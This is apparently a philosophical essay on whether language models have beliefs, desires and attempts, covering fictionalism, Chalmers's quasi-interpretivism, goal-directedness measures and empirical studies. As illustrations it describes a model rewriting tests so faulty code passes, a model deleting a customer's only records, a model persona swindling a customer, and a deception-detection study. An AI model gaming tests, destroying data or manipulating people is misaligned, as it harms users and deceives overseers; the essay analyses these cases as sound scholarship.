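Joyce considers a fictionalist who denies that belief exists but says that a weaker attitude, acceptance, does. He rejects this option because people would then accept, rather than believe, that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. The fictionalist would have the same attitude toward the fiction that people have beliefs as toward any ordinary fact.

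Joyce's own suggestion is to translate the theory. When people say that Mary believes something, her brain is probably in some distinctive state, which Joyce calls state B. When they say that she is only making believe, it is probably in a different state, M. A fictionalist can recommend being in state M towards claims about beliefs, and use "make-believe" as shorthand for it, without admitting that it really is make-believe. Joyce compares this to the case of women once accused of witchcraft, who may have had something in common even though they weren't witches. He grants that fictionalism as usually stated is still, strictly speaking, false.

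This rescues something like fictionalism, but in a form that Toon wouldn't want. Toon's reason for being a fictionalist was that talk about the mind shouldn't have to depend on discoveries about the brain. On Joyce's translation it does depend on them, because there may turn out to be no single state that people are in whenever they make believe.

Toon argues instead that pretending is taking part in a public activity with rules, not being in an inner state. An actor at the end of a long tour may spend the performance planning his weekend, yet he is still pretending to be Inspector Goole because he is taking part in such an activity. Toon adapts a story by Wilfrid Sellars about people whose language described only behaviour until a genius called Jones taught them to talk about thoughts. In Toon's version, they could already tell stories and play games, so when Jones offered them the mind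 as a metaphor, they knew how to use it.

One might object that a man who wandered on stage and happened to speak the inspector's lines wouldn't be pretending, because he lacks the actor's intention. Toon could answer that the two men would behave differently, since the actor waits for his cues and would stop if the theatre caught fire. This answer is consistent with Toon's view that people have mental states because of how they behave.

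But Toon also has to explain how words get their meaning without starting from what speakers intend. Paul Grice proposed, roughly, that to mean something by an utterance is to intend it to produce a certain belief in the hearer. Toon can't use this, because he thinks many beliefs and intentions consist partly in how people use language. He suggests that language arose when members of a community rewarded one another for using sounds in the same way, so that a word came to have a correct use, much as a screwdriver does. He admits that this is only a sketch, and that his fictionalism is incomplete without a theory of meaning. His view of language also separates him from Dennett, who sees a single range of cases from the thermostat to Sherlock Holmes. Toon thinks language has a different kind of intentionality, which comes from social rules.

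Someone who is a fictionalist only about machines avoids the objection. She can hold that she really has beliefs and intentions, and that she is really pretending when she says that the chess program wants the queen. Her pretence doesn't require the program to have a mind. But she needs a reason for treating the two cases differently, since the patterns that justify her pretence about the program are of the same kind as those by which she knows what her friends want.

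## Language models and the proposal to leave real belief undecided

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Unlike a chess program, it can comment on what it is doing, for example by printing "I'm trying to find the bug" while it searches someone's code. If its first repair fails, it will often print an explanation of what went wrong and make another. Many people who would never say that a thermostat wants anything find it hard to describe this behavior without words like "wants" and "tries".

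But a model's stated aims change easily. If a company's instructions give it the role of a salesman, it may print that it wants the customer to stay, but given the role of a consumer adviser, the same model may print that it wants to help her cancel. A person whose stated aims changed like this would seem to be lying or acting, and neither description obviously fits a model.

Some people credit language models with human-like capacities, while others see only shallow pattern matching. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace this dispute to old disagreements about language and cognition. Dung and Thormann (2026) call people "inflationists" if they think mental states play a key role in explaining what the models can do.

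### Libraries and new names

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine a rival explanation, which they develop from Alison Gopnik's work and call bibliotechnism. On this view, a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. It passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own.

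Unlike a library, which holds copies of what people wrote, a language model produces sentences that nobody has written before, so bibliotechnists have to explain how those sentences can mean anything. Lederman and Mahowald first offer them an explanation based on what they call derivative meaning. If a page blows into a faulty photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because a chain of causes connects it to an author who used the name.

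A program that copies single words at random from a pile of books might, by chance, print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word would have a derivative meaning, but Lederman and Mahowald think the sentence would have none, like sand that the wind has blown into the shape of letters. A second program, which swaps the name in a human sentence for another, might print "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the sentences people give it. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that modern models preserve a subtler feature of human writing, namely that a reader could understand it by following the conventions of the language.

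This defence doesn't cover new names. Suppose a user asks a model to write code that draws a castle, and the model labels one tower "Orrinmoor". Later it writes that Orrinmoor needs a taller roof. The name seems to refer to the tower, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training data, because nobody had used it for that tower before. When a person names something, we explain what the name refers to by her intention to use the word for that thing. Interpretivists can explain the model's label in the same way, if attributing beliefs and intentions to the model accounts well for what it does. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* adds that such attributions can be useful even where lower-level details could explain the same behaviour.

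A bibliotechnist might reply that the user names the tower by reading the label and accepting it. That is plausible once she has written back about Orrinmoor. It is less plausible before she has looked at the drawing, though a determined sceptic can deny that the label refers to anything until she does. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that new names are evidence of intentions if interpretivism is true, and a problem for bibliotechnism either way.

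### Whether the words mean anything

*The Outputs of Large Language Models Are Meaningless* argues in the opposite direction. Its first premise is that a model's outputs have literal meanings only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and its second is that models can't plausibly have those intentions. It concludes that the outputs have no literal meaning.

The photocopier example counts against the first premise if that premise requires a new intention each time a word appears. Someone who is sure that the model named the tower will doubt the second premise. Neither objection is decisive, because a defender can say that the photocopy depends on its author's intentions and that the tower has no name.

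If the argument is sound, a model that writes "I'm trying to find the bug" isn't reporting an aim, either truly or falsely. But it might still be trying to find the bug, just as a dog can try to get through a fence even though its bark isn't a statement. Someone who wants to know what the model is trying to do can look at which files it opens and what it changes in them.

People do learn things from chatbots, though, which is puzzling if the words are meaningless. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, explains this by proposing that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but have meanings within a make-believe. If a student asks for the boiling point of ethanol and the screen shows 78 °C, she pretends that something has told her so. If the outputs are reliable, she can gain knowledge this way, much as she can from a thermometer. Mallory calls this quasi-testimony. The pretence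 concerns what the words mean, so it is narrower than Toon's, which covers beliefs and desires in general.

### A board inside the model

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein split the question of whether language models have beliefs and desires into two parts. They ask whether the models have internal representations of the world, and whether they have robust dispositions to act.

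Goldstein and Levinstein's main evidence that language models have internal representations is a small model called Othello-GPT. Researchers trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. They trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the sixty-four squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite studies in which a model's outputs depend on such internal states. They conclude that language models satisfy the main conditions that philosophers have placed on representing something.

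*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that believing something takes a particular kind of internal state, and that carrying information isn't enough. Even creatures with beliefs have representations that aren't beliefs. A novelist can represent every room of her detective's flat without believing that the flat exists, and a model writing the novel may do the same.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open the second question, whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough that the best explanation is that they promote some goal. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive. This question matters more than the first for deciding whether a system is trying, as Othello-GPT illustrates. Othello-GPT tended to print legal moves, but a legal move can be a terrible one, so the probe's success gives no reason to say that the model was trying to win.

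### Playing a part

A model may be like a novelist, whose characters have aims she doesn't share. Murray Shanahan describes conversational systems as playing roles, and thinks a model plays a distribution of characters at once rather than a fixed one. He has illustrated this elsewhere with twenty questions. A person who plays honestly chooses an object and answers accordingly, but a model need not have chosen one. If the user asks it to regenerate the reply that reveals the object, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well. A user who said the model had been thinking of a teapot all along would be wrong, even though every answer fit a teapot.

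*Fictionalism about Personas* compares three accounts of what happens when a model takes on a character, or persona. Realists say that the model has the character's mental states, simulationists say that it simulates the character, and fictionalists say that it generates a fictional character. The paper defends fictionalism about the familiar helpful assistant. On this view, someone who says what the assistant believes can be serious, just as a critic is serious when she says that Macbeth wants the crown. Toon's fictionalist, by contrast, is pretending when she says what someone believes.

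Comparing a model to an actor is less reassuring when the model can send emails or move money. An actor who plays Macbeth isn't trying to kill anyone. But suppose a model plays a swindler and rewords its messages each time a customer hesitates, until she pays. Its behaviour has adjusted to obstacles and led to a real payment. Someone who thinks trying requires only goal-directed behaviour can say there was an attempt to get the customer's money, even if the swindler is fictional. They may still wonder whether to attribute the attempt to the swindler or to the model.

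### What Chalmers stipulates

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to discuss all this without first settling what belief is. His paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), which Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes at length, starts from interpretivism. Chalmers notes that most philosophers don't think being interpretable as a believer is enough to be one. So he keeps interpretivism's condition and changes what it defines:

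- A system has a **quasi-belief** that *p* if it is behaviourally interpretable, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as believing that *p*.
- A system has a **quasi-desire** for something if it is behaviourally interpretable, under an appropriate scheme, as desiring it.

Chalmers calls this quasi-interpretivism. Block's lookup table may refute interpretivism, which is a theory of what belief is, but no counterexample can refute Chalmers's definition, because it is a stipulation, though it might turn out to be useless. Similarly, if a railway defines a child as anyone under sixteen for the purpose of selling tickets, the existence of a very mature fifteen-year-old doesn't show that the railway has made a mistake.

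The definition leaves open whether a system has real beliefs. A model that quasi-believes that Paris is in France may or may not also believe it. People have quasi-beliefs too, since their behaviour is interpretable in the same way. So saying that models have "only" quasi-beliefs misuses the term, unless the speaker has a separate argument that they lack real ones.

Quasi-beliefs can still explain behaviour. If a model quasi-desires to be as helpful as possible, and quasi-believes that a certain solution to a puzzle would be the most helpful reply, then other things being equal it will give that solution. DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretivism ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems. Chalmers can agree, because he ascribes only quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, without claiming that they are mental states.

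The method can be extended to trying, although Chalmers does not do this himself. A system makes a **quasi-attempt** at an outcome if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as trying to bring that outcome about. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix code until it passes a set of tests. After three failed fixes, the model rewrites the tests so the faulty code passes. Her colleagues may say that it tried to cheat. She can call this a quasi-attempt to get a passing result by altering the tests, without saying whether the model intended anything.

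Whether a quasi-attempt is a real attempt depends on the theory of trying. If trying requires an intention, a quasi-attempt may fall short. If it requires only behaviour that the system itself guides towards an outcome, then rewriting the tests to get a pass was a real attempt, and the programmer can drop the "quasi". For it to be an attempt to *cheat*, it seems the model must also have had some information that the tests were off limits, and "cheating" must describe its goal better than "getting the tests to pass".

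### How unlike a belief a quasi-belief can be

The prefix in "quasi-belief" may make models seem more like people than they are. A woman who believes her keys are in the kitchen will look for them there, tell her husband they are there, and be surprised if they aren't. A model might print the right folder when someone asks where a file is, then search the wrong one when it needs the file itself. Calling its state a quasi-belief suggests that the state is close to a belief, and hides which of a belief's usual effects are missing.

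Congdon makes the related objection that a model's quasi-beliefs "invert instantly" if a user tells it to act as a villain. He thinks that if one prompt can do this, "quasi-belief" describes a context-dependent prediction rather than a psychological state. He suggests saying instead that models "predict" and "steer". This change makes little difference to questions about trying, because the least demanding account of trying requires only steering towards an outcome.

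Chalmers anticipates the complaint that models are too unstable or too unlike us to interpret, and replies that "a core of consistency is enough for interpretation to get a grip". Where a model's behaviour on a subject is inconsistent, it lacks quasi-beliefs about that subject. He also said in a lecture at Lehigh University that a model's quasi-beliefs and quasi-goals can differ with its mode of operation, which depends on its inputs (Randall, 2026, *David Chalmers delivers 40th Selfridge Lecture*). He can therefore attribute one set to the villain and another to the assistant.

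This is a good answer to the claim that models have no quasi-beliefs, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports that attributing beliefs helps predict the behavior of highly capable models. But each added mode makes the description longer. If an interpreter needed a new set of quasi-beliefs for each prompt, her description would be little more than a list of prompts and replies, and by Dennett's standard there would be no real pattern.

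The reply also doesn't prevent readers from assuming too much. The programmer can avoid misleading her colleagues by saying which behavior she expects the quasi-belief to predict. She could write, "It quasi-believes the file is in the folder, at least when someone asks." The wording is clumsy, but her colleagues would know not to rely on the model to look there.

Congdon also complains that the definition is too broad. It would mean that ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, quasi-desires to know more about the person typing. Chalmers accepts this sort of consequence and calls quasi-beliefs "cheap". A robotic vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Tightening the scheme of interpretation would make the definition stricter. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes pure interpretivism (which it calls interpretationism) from supplemented versions that add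 background conditions, partly to exclude thermometers. Bennett's unity condition could be one of these conditions. It could exclude ELIZA, which mostly turned the user's own sentences into questions by fixed rules, because those rules describe its behaviour without mentioning curiosity.

### The model, the persona or the conversation

Suppose two people playing each other at chess ask the same language model for advice in separate conversations. The model recommends moves that help White in one conversation and Black in the other. If the quasi-desires belong to the model, it quasi-desires both that White win and that Black win. If they belong to the conversations, there are two quasi-agents with opposite aims, and neither has conflicting quasi-desires.

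Chalmers considers four candidates for what the user's interlocutor is. The first is the model itself, but a model is a set of numbers that computes nothing until hardware runs it. The second is a particular piece of hardware, but providers run many people's conversations on the same machines and may move a conversation from one machine to another between messages. The third is a virtual instance, a running copy of the model that different machines sustain at different times. Chalmers rejects this too, because a provider can switch to a different model in the middle of a conversation and the interlocutor apparently continues.

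He prefers the fourth candidate, which he calls a thread. After an instance replies, the system sends the conversation so far, including the user's next message, to the instance that will produce the next reply. This second instance is the successor of the first, even if it is the same instance. A thread is a series of these processing steps, each the successor of the one before. Roughly, each step has the memories of the previous one.

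Jonathan Birch argues that a lasting interlocutor is an illusion. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* quotes his example of a conversation in which data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas handle successive steps. He compares the model to a medical practice where the patient sees a different doctor each time. Even if each doctor leaves a full transcript for the next, the patient hasn't had the same doctor throughout.

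Chalmers would compare the thread to a shopping cart on Amazon's website. Machines in many places keep track of the cart, but a customer who puts a book in it on Monday can find it there on Tuesday. The cart is a real virtual object, although no single machine contains it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* adds that Birch's doctors differ in far more than their notes. For a fair comparison, each new doctor would need both the transcript and the same brain as the last doctor.

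Birch mainly asks whether users are right to think that a conscious friend is there. A thread could be the right thing to interpret even if it is not a friend. In the case of the rewritten tests, the three failed repairs may have happened on three machines and the rewriting on a fourth. Only the behaviour of the whole thread, not that of any single machine, then looks like resorting to the tests after honest repairs had failed. Since a quasi-attempt depends on what someone can interpret, this is a good reason to attribute it to the thread.

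Some quasi-states may belong to the model rather than to a single thread. Congdon mentions that Anthropic's Claude models tend to support animal welfare whatever the conversation. An interpreter who credited this tendency separately to each of a million threads would miss that they share it. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly treat questions about representation as mainly about the language model, and questions about action as mainly about the chatbot that companies build on it.

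It is harder to say whether a model's personas are separate quasi-agents. Chalmers asked his Lehigh audience to imagine a work-bot and a home-bot that run on the same hardware but have separate memories and personalities, like the work and home selves who share a body in the television series *Severance*. He said that if we count those selves as distinct individuals, we should count the two bots as distinct too. But when a user tells a model halfway through a conversation to become a villain, the memory continues and the personality changes. Judged by memory, there is one quasi-agent whose aims have changed, while judged by personality there are two. Chalmers leans toward psychological accounts of identity, but these don't settle the case, because memory and personality are both psychological. An interpreter can choose whichever description predicts better. If the villain uses what the user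 told the assistant, that will be the description that treats them as one.

### The argument from usefulness

Neither Dennett nor Chalmers sets out the following argument in these words, but it draws on both.

1. How well an attribution of beliefs, desires or attempts predicts a system depends on whether the system's behaviour has a certain pattern.
2. Someone can establish that the behaviour has this pattern without a theory of which inner states, if any, make something a real belief or intention.
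3. So an attribution that someone makes for the sake of prediction doesn't have to wait for that theory.

The first step is false if "the pattern" means only what the system has done so far. Suppose two coding models have each repaired a hundred bugs honestly, but one of them would rewrite the tests if a bug were hard enough. Their records are the same, but when a hard bug arrives, "it is trying to repair the code" will correctly predict the behavior of only one. The pattern therefore has to include what each system *would* do. A realist may correctly point out that something inside the models must explain the difference, just as gears explain why a clock keeps good time. But the owner's prediction that the clock will be right tomorrow depends on its keeping good time, whatever the mechanism.

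This puts more weight on the second step, because nobody can observe everything a system would do. How it handles a hundred easy bugs doesn't show what it will do with a hard one. Looking inside the system may help. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* reports that Chalmers has himself proposed logging a system's goals and judgements as they occur. A log for a chess-playing system might record the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. Building such a log may well require discoveries about how the system works inside. But an engineer who found that a certain internal state always came before the model rewrote its tests could use that state to predict the next rewriting without deciding whether it was an intention.

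Language models raise a more awkward problem, because interpreting them mostly means reading what they print. If their words mean something only when intentions lie behind them, an interpreter who takes those words at face value seems to have already assumed that the model has intentions, which she was supposed to leave open. Lederman and Mahowald's notion of derivative meaning is one way out, since it allows text to mean something even if the model intends nothing. Mallory's appeal to make-believe is another. Some evidence, such as whether the test file has changed, also doesn't depend on interpreting the model's words.

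An interpreter also needs a view of what makes a scheme of interpretation appropriate, including how much rationality to expect, so Stich and Dennett's disagreement about the lemonade seller arises again. But they disagree there about how to interpret behaviour, and the second step is only that an interpreter can do without a theory of inner states. The step therefore holds, although establishing the pattern may take much more work than chatting to a model for an afternoon.

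The conclusion follows, but it only allows the programmer to use the attribution. It doesn't establish whether the attribution is literally true. Epicycles were useful for predicting the positions of planets, even though planets don't move on them. If she wants to assert something true as well as useful, she can accept interpretivism, say "quasi-attempt", or adopt an account of trying whose requirements her evidence already meets.

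The conclusion applies to intervention as well as prediction. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* observes that people attribute mental states to one another and then use those attributions to intervene. If the model rewrote the tests because it quasi-believed that they were out of date, telling it that they are correct should stop it. If it quasi-desired a pass by any means, she will have to lock the file or forbid the model to touch the tests. She can choose between these remedies by trying them, again without a theory of belief.

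### Blame

Suppose a company's model is assigned to free space on a server and deletes a customer's only copy of her records. The engineer who has to prevent a repeat can call this a quasi-attempt to free space and ask what information the model lacked, but the customer wants to know who is to blame.

If blaming the model just meant trying to change its behaviour, the pattern would be enough for her too. But people who blame someone usually also think he deserves it. On Yaffe's account of criminal attempts, a would-be criminal is at fault because his intention commits him to the crime. A quasi-attempt shows only that someone could interpret the behaviour as coming from such a commitment. The puppets under Martian control were just as predictable as people, but nobody who knew about the Martians would blame the puppets.

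*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) proposes the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy, while its objectives and the conditions of its use remain grounded in human decisions. The term implies a functional sort of agency but doesn't presuppose human-like intentions or moral responsibility. If the customer thinks of the model this way, they will ask who gave it permission to delete files and why nobody had made a backup. This doesn't prove that no machine could ever deserve blame. But a company that moved from "the model tried to free space" to "so it was the model's fault" would be excusing its own staff with a description that is good for prediction.

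Anyone who wanted to blame the system would still have to identify the right thing to blame. If the quasi-attempt belonged to a thread, that thread may have ended when the task did. Retraining the model would change later threads, which didn't delete anything.

### Moral standing

Whether people can wrong a model also depends on more than prediction. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that one important account of harm appeals to the satisfaction of desires, though they allow that harm may also require consciousness. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs and desires according to every viable interpretationist theory and to theories that explain belief by a narrow range of dispositions. If one of these theories and a desire-based account of harm are both correct, people may be able to harm such an agent by frustrating its desires.

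Quasi-desires alone can't support this conclusion. A robotic vacuum cleaner with a map has a quasi-desire to cover the whole flat. Shutting it in a cupboard frustrates that quasi-desire, but hardly anyone would think this harms the machine. We may be able to predict its route perfectly from the quasi-desire, but we can't infer from this whether it has an interest in getting out. Freire and colleagues similarly say that attributing agency to a system doesn't automatically imply that it has experiences or welfare.

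Leaving the question undecided is also a more serious problem for language models. An engineer can predict a model just as well without knowing whether it really wants anything, but someone worried about harming it has to decide whether to keep using it before she knows. Chalmers claims, in the abstract of a talk at Caltech's *Identity and Consciousness in Large Language Models* (2025), that even quasi-agency raises many crucial issues. One of them is how many candidates for moral concern there are. If a million people each have a conversation with the same model, there may be one candidate or a million. If the candidate is the model, the decision to retire it needs care. If each conversation thread is a candidate, the same question might arise whenever someone deletes a chat.

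## Testing whether an attribution of belief or trying predicts behaviour

If someone says a robot is trying to reach its charging station, we can ask how well this predicts the robot's next move compared with another description. Dennett made this kind of comparison in his contest between the human and the Martian, but he did not score their predictions. Computer scientists have since given such descriptions exact probabilities, so an observer can calculate how strongly a system's behaviour favours one description over another.

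### A triangle among balloons

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two ways of describing a system. To describe it as a device is to give a rule that connects its inputs with its outputs. To describe it as an agent is to give a goal that it pursues. Every system has descriptions of both kinds, so the question is which kind makes its behaviour less surprising. (They left out Dennett's design stance.)

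The observer begins with a stock of possible rules and a stock of possible goals. For each rule, she works out how probable the system's outputs would be if it followed that rule. She then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to the rules she found more plausible at the start, and does the same for the goals. If she initially thought the system was equally likely to be a device or an agent, Bayes' theorem gives

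P(agent | behaviour) = *M*(agent) / (*M*(agent) + *M*(device)),

where *M* is the average for each stock. The agents don't have to be perfect. Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and they averaged over many values of ε, so a clumsy agent can still count as one.

They tried this on a triangle in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device rule set the triangle's next move based on its last move and what was in the square ahead. There were about 280 trillion such rules but only four goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by about 940 to one. The odds also favoured the agent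 description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach with a simple rule.

The result depends on which goals the observer has considered. In one run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, turned back before reaching it and went to the green one. The device description was better when each agent had to keep a single goal. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent description was much better for the same moves.

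In another run, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the calculation favoured the device description. The calculation didn't test the description of the triangle as trying to avoid walls, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals. Orseau and colleagues think this description loses its appeal once we notice that a simple reaction explains everything the triangle does, and Bennett's unity condition supports them.

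A description can also be more probable than its rival and still predict poorly. When the triangle moved at random for a hundred steps, the device description was 92% probable. But an observer who gave each direction a probability of one in four would have predicted the path slightly better than either description did. To find out whether attributing a goal helps predict behaviour at all, we also need to compare it with guessing.

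### How goal-directed a mouse is

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) draw on Dennett to measure how goal-directed a system is. They count a system as goal-directed towards something to the extent that we can predict its decisions well by supposing that it is optimising for that thing.

Their main example is a mouse with a piece of cheese on its left or its right. It can see which, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Suppose that getting the cheese is worth +1 to it and missing the cheese −1. We can't predict the mouse by assuming that it always makes the better choice, because it doesn't. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider mice of every level of competence. At each level, they use the prediction that is as random as possible while still getting the cheese that often, so that it builds in no further assumptions. For a single choice,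 this prediction is

*q*(*d* | *s*) = exp(β × E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(β × E[*U* | *d*′, *s*]),

where *s* is what the mouse sees, *d* is its move, *U* is the value of the outcome, and the sum covers all the moves *d*′ it could make. β measures how reliably it chooses the better move. If β is zero, it chooses at random. If β is the natural logarithm of 2, it goes towards the cheese with probability 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8, as this mouse does.

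The measure, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, compares the best of these predictions with a random guess:

MEG = max E[Σ (log *q*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*))].

Here *n* is the number of options, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and E is an average over the system's actual behaviour. The maximum is reached at the level of competence that best predicts this behaviour. For the mouse, the prediction scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while a guess scores ln ½ = −0.69, so its goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that ignored the cheese would score zero.

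A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could put a minus sign in front of scores that come from a negative β. The sign would be needed to tell whether the mouse is trying to reach the cheese or avoid it.

A low score doesn't show that a system isn't trying. MacDermott and colleagues say that their score measures the evidence for goal-directedness, and that a system may have goals even when such evidence is lacking. In an experiment on a grid with a cliff, they enlarged the target area, and the score of the best strategy for reaching it fell. More ways of moving about the grid now led to success, so success was weaker evidence that the system had aimed at the target. If O'Shaughnessy was right that people try even when success is easy, a system that reaches a large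 target may be trying just as much as one that reaches a small target.

The measure also can't always distinguish an end from a means. Suppose a robot's moves affect whether its battery gets charged only by affecting whether it reaches the charging station. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the robot will then seem at least as goal-directed towards reaching the station as towards charging its battery. If it always has to reach the station to charge, its moves look the same whichever of the two is its goal.

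The score also depends on which outcomes the observer measures. A program that always prints the same sentence is perfectly goal-directed towards printing that sentence, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would tell us little. An outcome outside the text, such as whether software works after the model edits it, would be more informative.

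### Three moves north

A robot is crossing a warehouse floor one square at a time. Its charging station is due east. One engineer thinks it is trying to reach the station, while another thinks it is running a fixed routine that sends it east. To allow for slips, each gives a probability of 0.9 to the move her hypothesis predicts and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three directions.

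While the way is clear, both hypotheses predict a move east equally well, so fifty moves east favour neither. If the engineers started with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the routine, perhaps because most of the robots in this warehouse run one, their odds should still be 9 to 1.

Then somebody leaves a long shelf across the robot's path. The quickest way round is three squares to the north. If the robot is trying to reach the station, it should go north three times. If it is running the routine, it should keep pushing east against the shelf. It goes north three times. The goal hypothesis gave each of these moves a probability of 0.9, and the routine gave each of them 0.1/3, so the three moves together favour the goal by

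(0.9 ÷ (0.1/3))³ = 27³ = 19,683 to 1.

Dividing by the initial 9 to 1 against it leaves odds of 2,187 to 1 in favour of the goal.

These odds apply only to the two hypotheses the engineers compared. A third engineer might suggest that the robot follows the rule "if something is in front of you, turn left and keep going until you can pass". This rule also predicts three moves north, so the detour gives no reason to prefer the goal to the rule. To test between them, the engineers could place a shelf so that the quickest way round is to the south. If the robot goes south three times, the evidence will favour the goal over the left-turn rule by 19,683 to 1.

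The calculation also assumes that slips are independent. Suppose instead that there is a one in thirty chance that a wheel has jammed and will push the robot north every time. A robot running the routine would then make all three moves with a probability of about 1/30. Under the goal hypothesis, the probability is still 0.9³, or 0.729, so the moves favour that hypothesis by only about 22 to 1. The final odds are between 2 and 3 to 1, low enough to make the wheel worth checking.

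### One number behind sixteen answers

Language models are harder to test with physical objects such as a shelf. In a September 2026 paper, Smolin and Wilder tested whether one inferred degree of belief could predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same case.

The study used three kinds of case: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players in the game Werewolf who might secretly be the werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. It included 500 cases of each kind and asked the model for 16 outputs per case. For each patient, the model had to estimate the probability of kidney disease, rate its likelihood on two five-point scales, and make thirteen yes-or-no decisions.

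One of these decisions was whether to screen the patient. The other twelve presented four levels of risk in three different ways. For example, one prompt contained an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10%. In another, the model could take a bet that would win nine points if the patient had the disease and lose one point otherwise. In a third, missing a case was nine times as bad as screening a healthy patient. Someone who cares only about the expected payoff should say yes to all three or no to all three.

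Smolin and Wilder assumed that behind all 16 outputs was a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief that the patient had the disease. For each yes-or-no question, their main formula was

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*),

where logit(*z*) is the logarithm of the odds, *z*/(1 − *z*). The value of *z* changes from patient to patient. α and β change from question to question but stay the same for every patient, and β has to be positive, so a stronger belief in the disease always makes "yes" more likely. These restrictions matter because, without them, a single number could encode any set of answers whatsoever, much as a long enough decimal could encode a whole book.

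After fitting the formula to one group of cases, Smolin and Wilder tested it on others. They inferred *z* for each new case from the three judgements of probability and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then predicted the judgements from the decisions in the same way. They measured success partly by concordance, which is how often the predictions put two cases with different answers in the right order, with 0.5 expected from guessing. For highly capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 in all three domains, and it was much lower for weaker models. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one made hardly any difference.

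This is good evidence that the answers are consistent with each other, but not that they are correct. A model could be wrong about every patient and still get a high concordance if its decisions matched its mistaken estimates. This is appropriate for a test of belief, because people also act on their false beliefs.

In a more demanding test, Smolin and Wilder fitted a version of the formula to two of the three ways of presenting the risk and predicted the answers to the third. They also fitted it to two of the three domains and tested it on the remaining one. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent recommendation. In such cases, an observer has to know both the model's degree of belief and how the question was worded to predict its decision.

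The results also bear on whether a belief belongs to a model or to a particular conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. Evidence from one piece of reasoning still helped to predict the answers that followed another, though usually less well than evidence from the same piece. Attributing a belief to the model is therefore useful for prediction, but attributing it to the particular conversation usually predicts better.

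But these experiments test belief and provide little evidence about trying. In each case, the model makes a single decision about whether to screen a patient, and faces no obstacle that could make it change its approach. Most of the prompts also specify the model's goal, such as screening everyone whose risk is above 10%. To find out whether a model was trying to get patients screened, one would have to give it a task with several steps, such as booking an appointment, and see what it did when the first clinic was full. Smolin and Wilder say that future work should go beyond single decisions. They also accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

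### Two unknowns at once

Outside such experiments, an observer often has to work out a model's goals and beliefs together. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why this is hard. They ask how to test a detector for strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. The test would need examples that everyone could confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they argue that researchers don't yet have enough.

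Smith and colleagues share Dennett's approach to belief. We can often work out a system's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We can usually assume that an animal wants to eat or to escape from danger, so we can infer what it believes from its actions. With a language model, we may know only what it did. This is the same problem as with the man under the tree, but we can't assume a desire for the model as we could assume that the man wanted to stay dry.

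Smith and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about viruses. The user adds that a correct answer will help him build a biological weapon, that a wrong answer will make his project fail, and that the model must reply with a single letter. When they gave prompts like this to Google's Gemma 3 27B, it often picked a wrong letter, which could have been a lie meant to stop him, but it then explained that it was deliberately disrupting his plan. Someone trying to deceive him would hardly have told him so. Smith and colleagues think the model was more likely combining a refusal with the instruction to give a letter, though they allow that it might have been trying to deceive him and been bad at it. From the letter alone, they couldn't have told whether the model was trying to deceive him, refusing, or simply ignorant about viruses.

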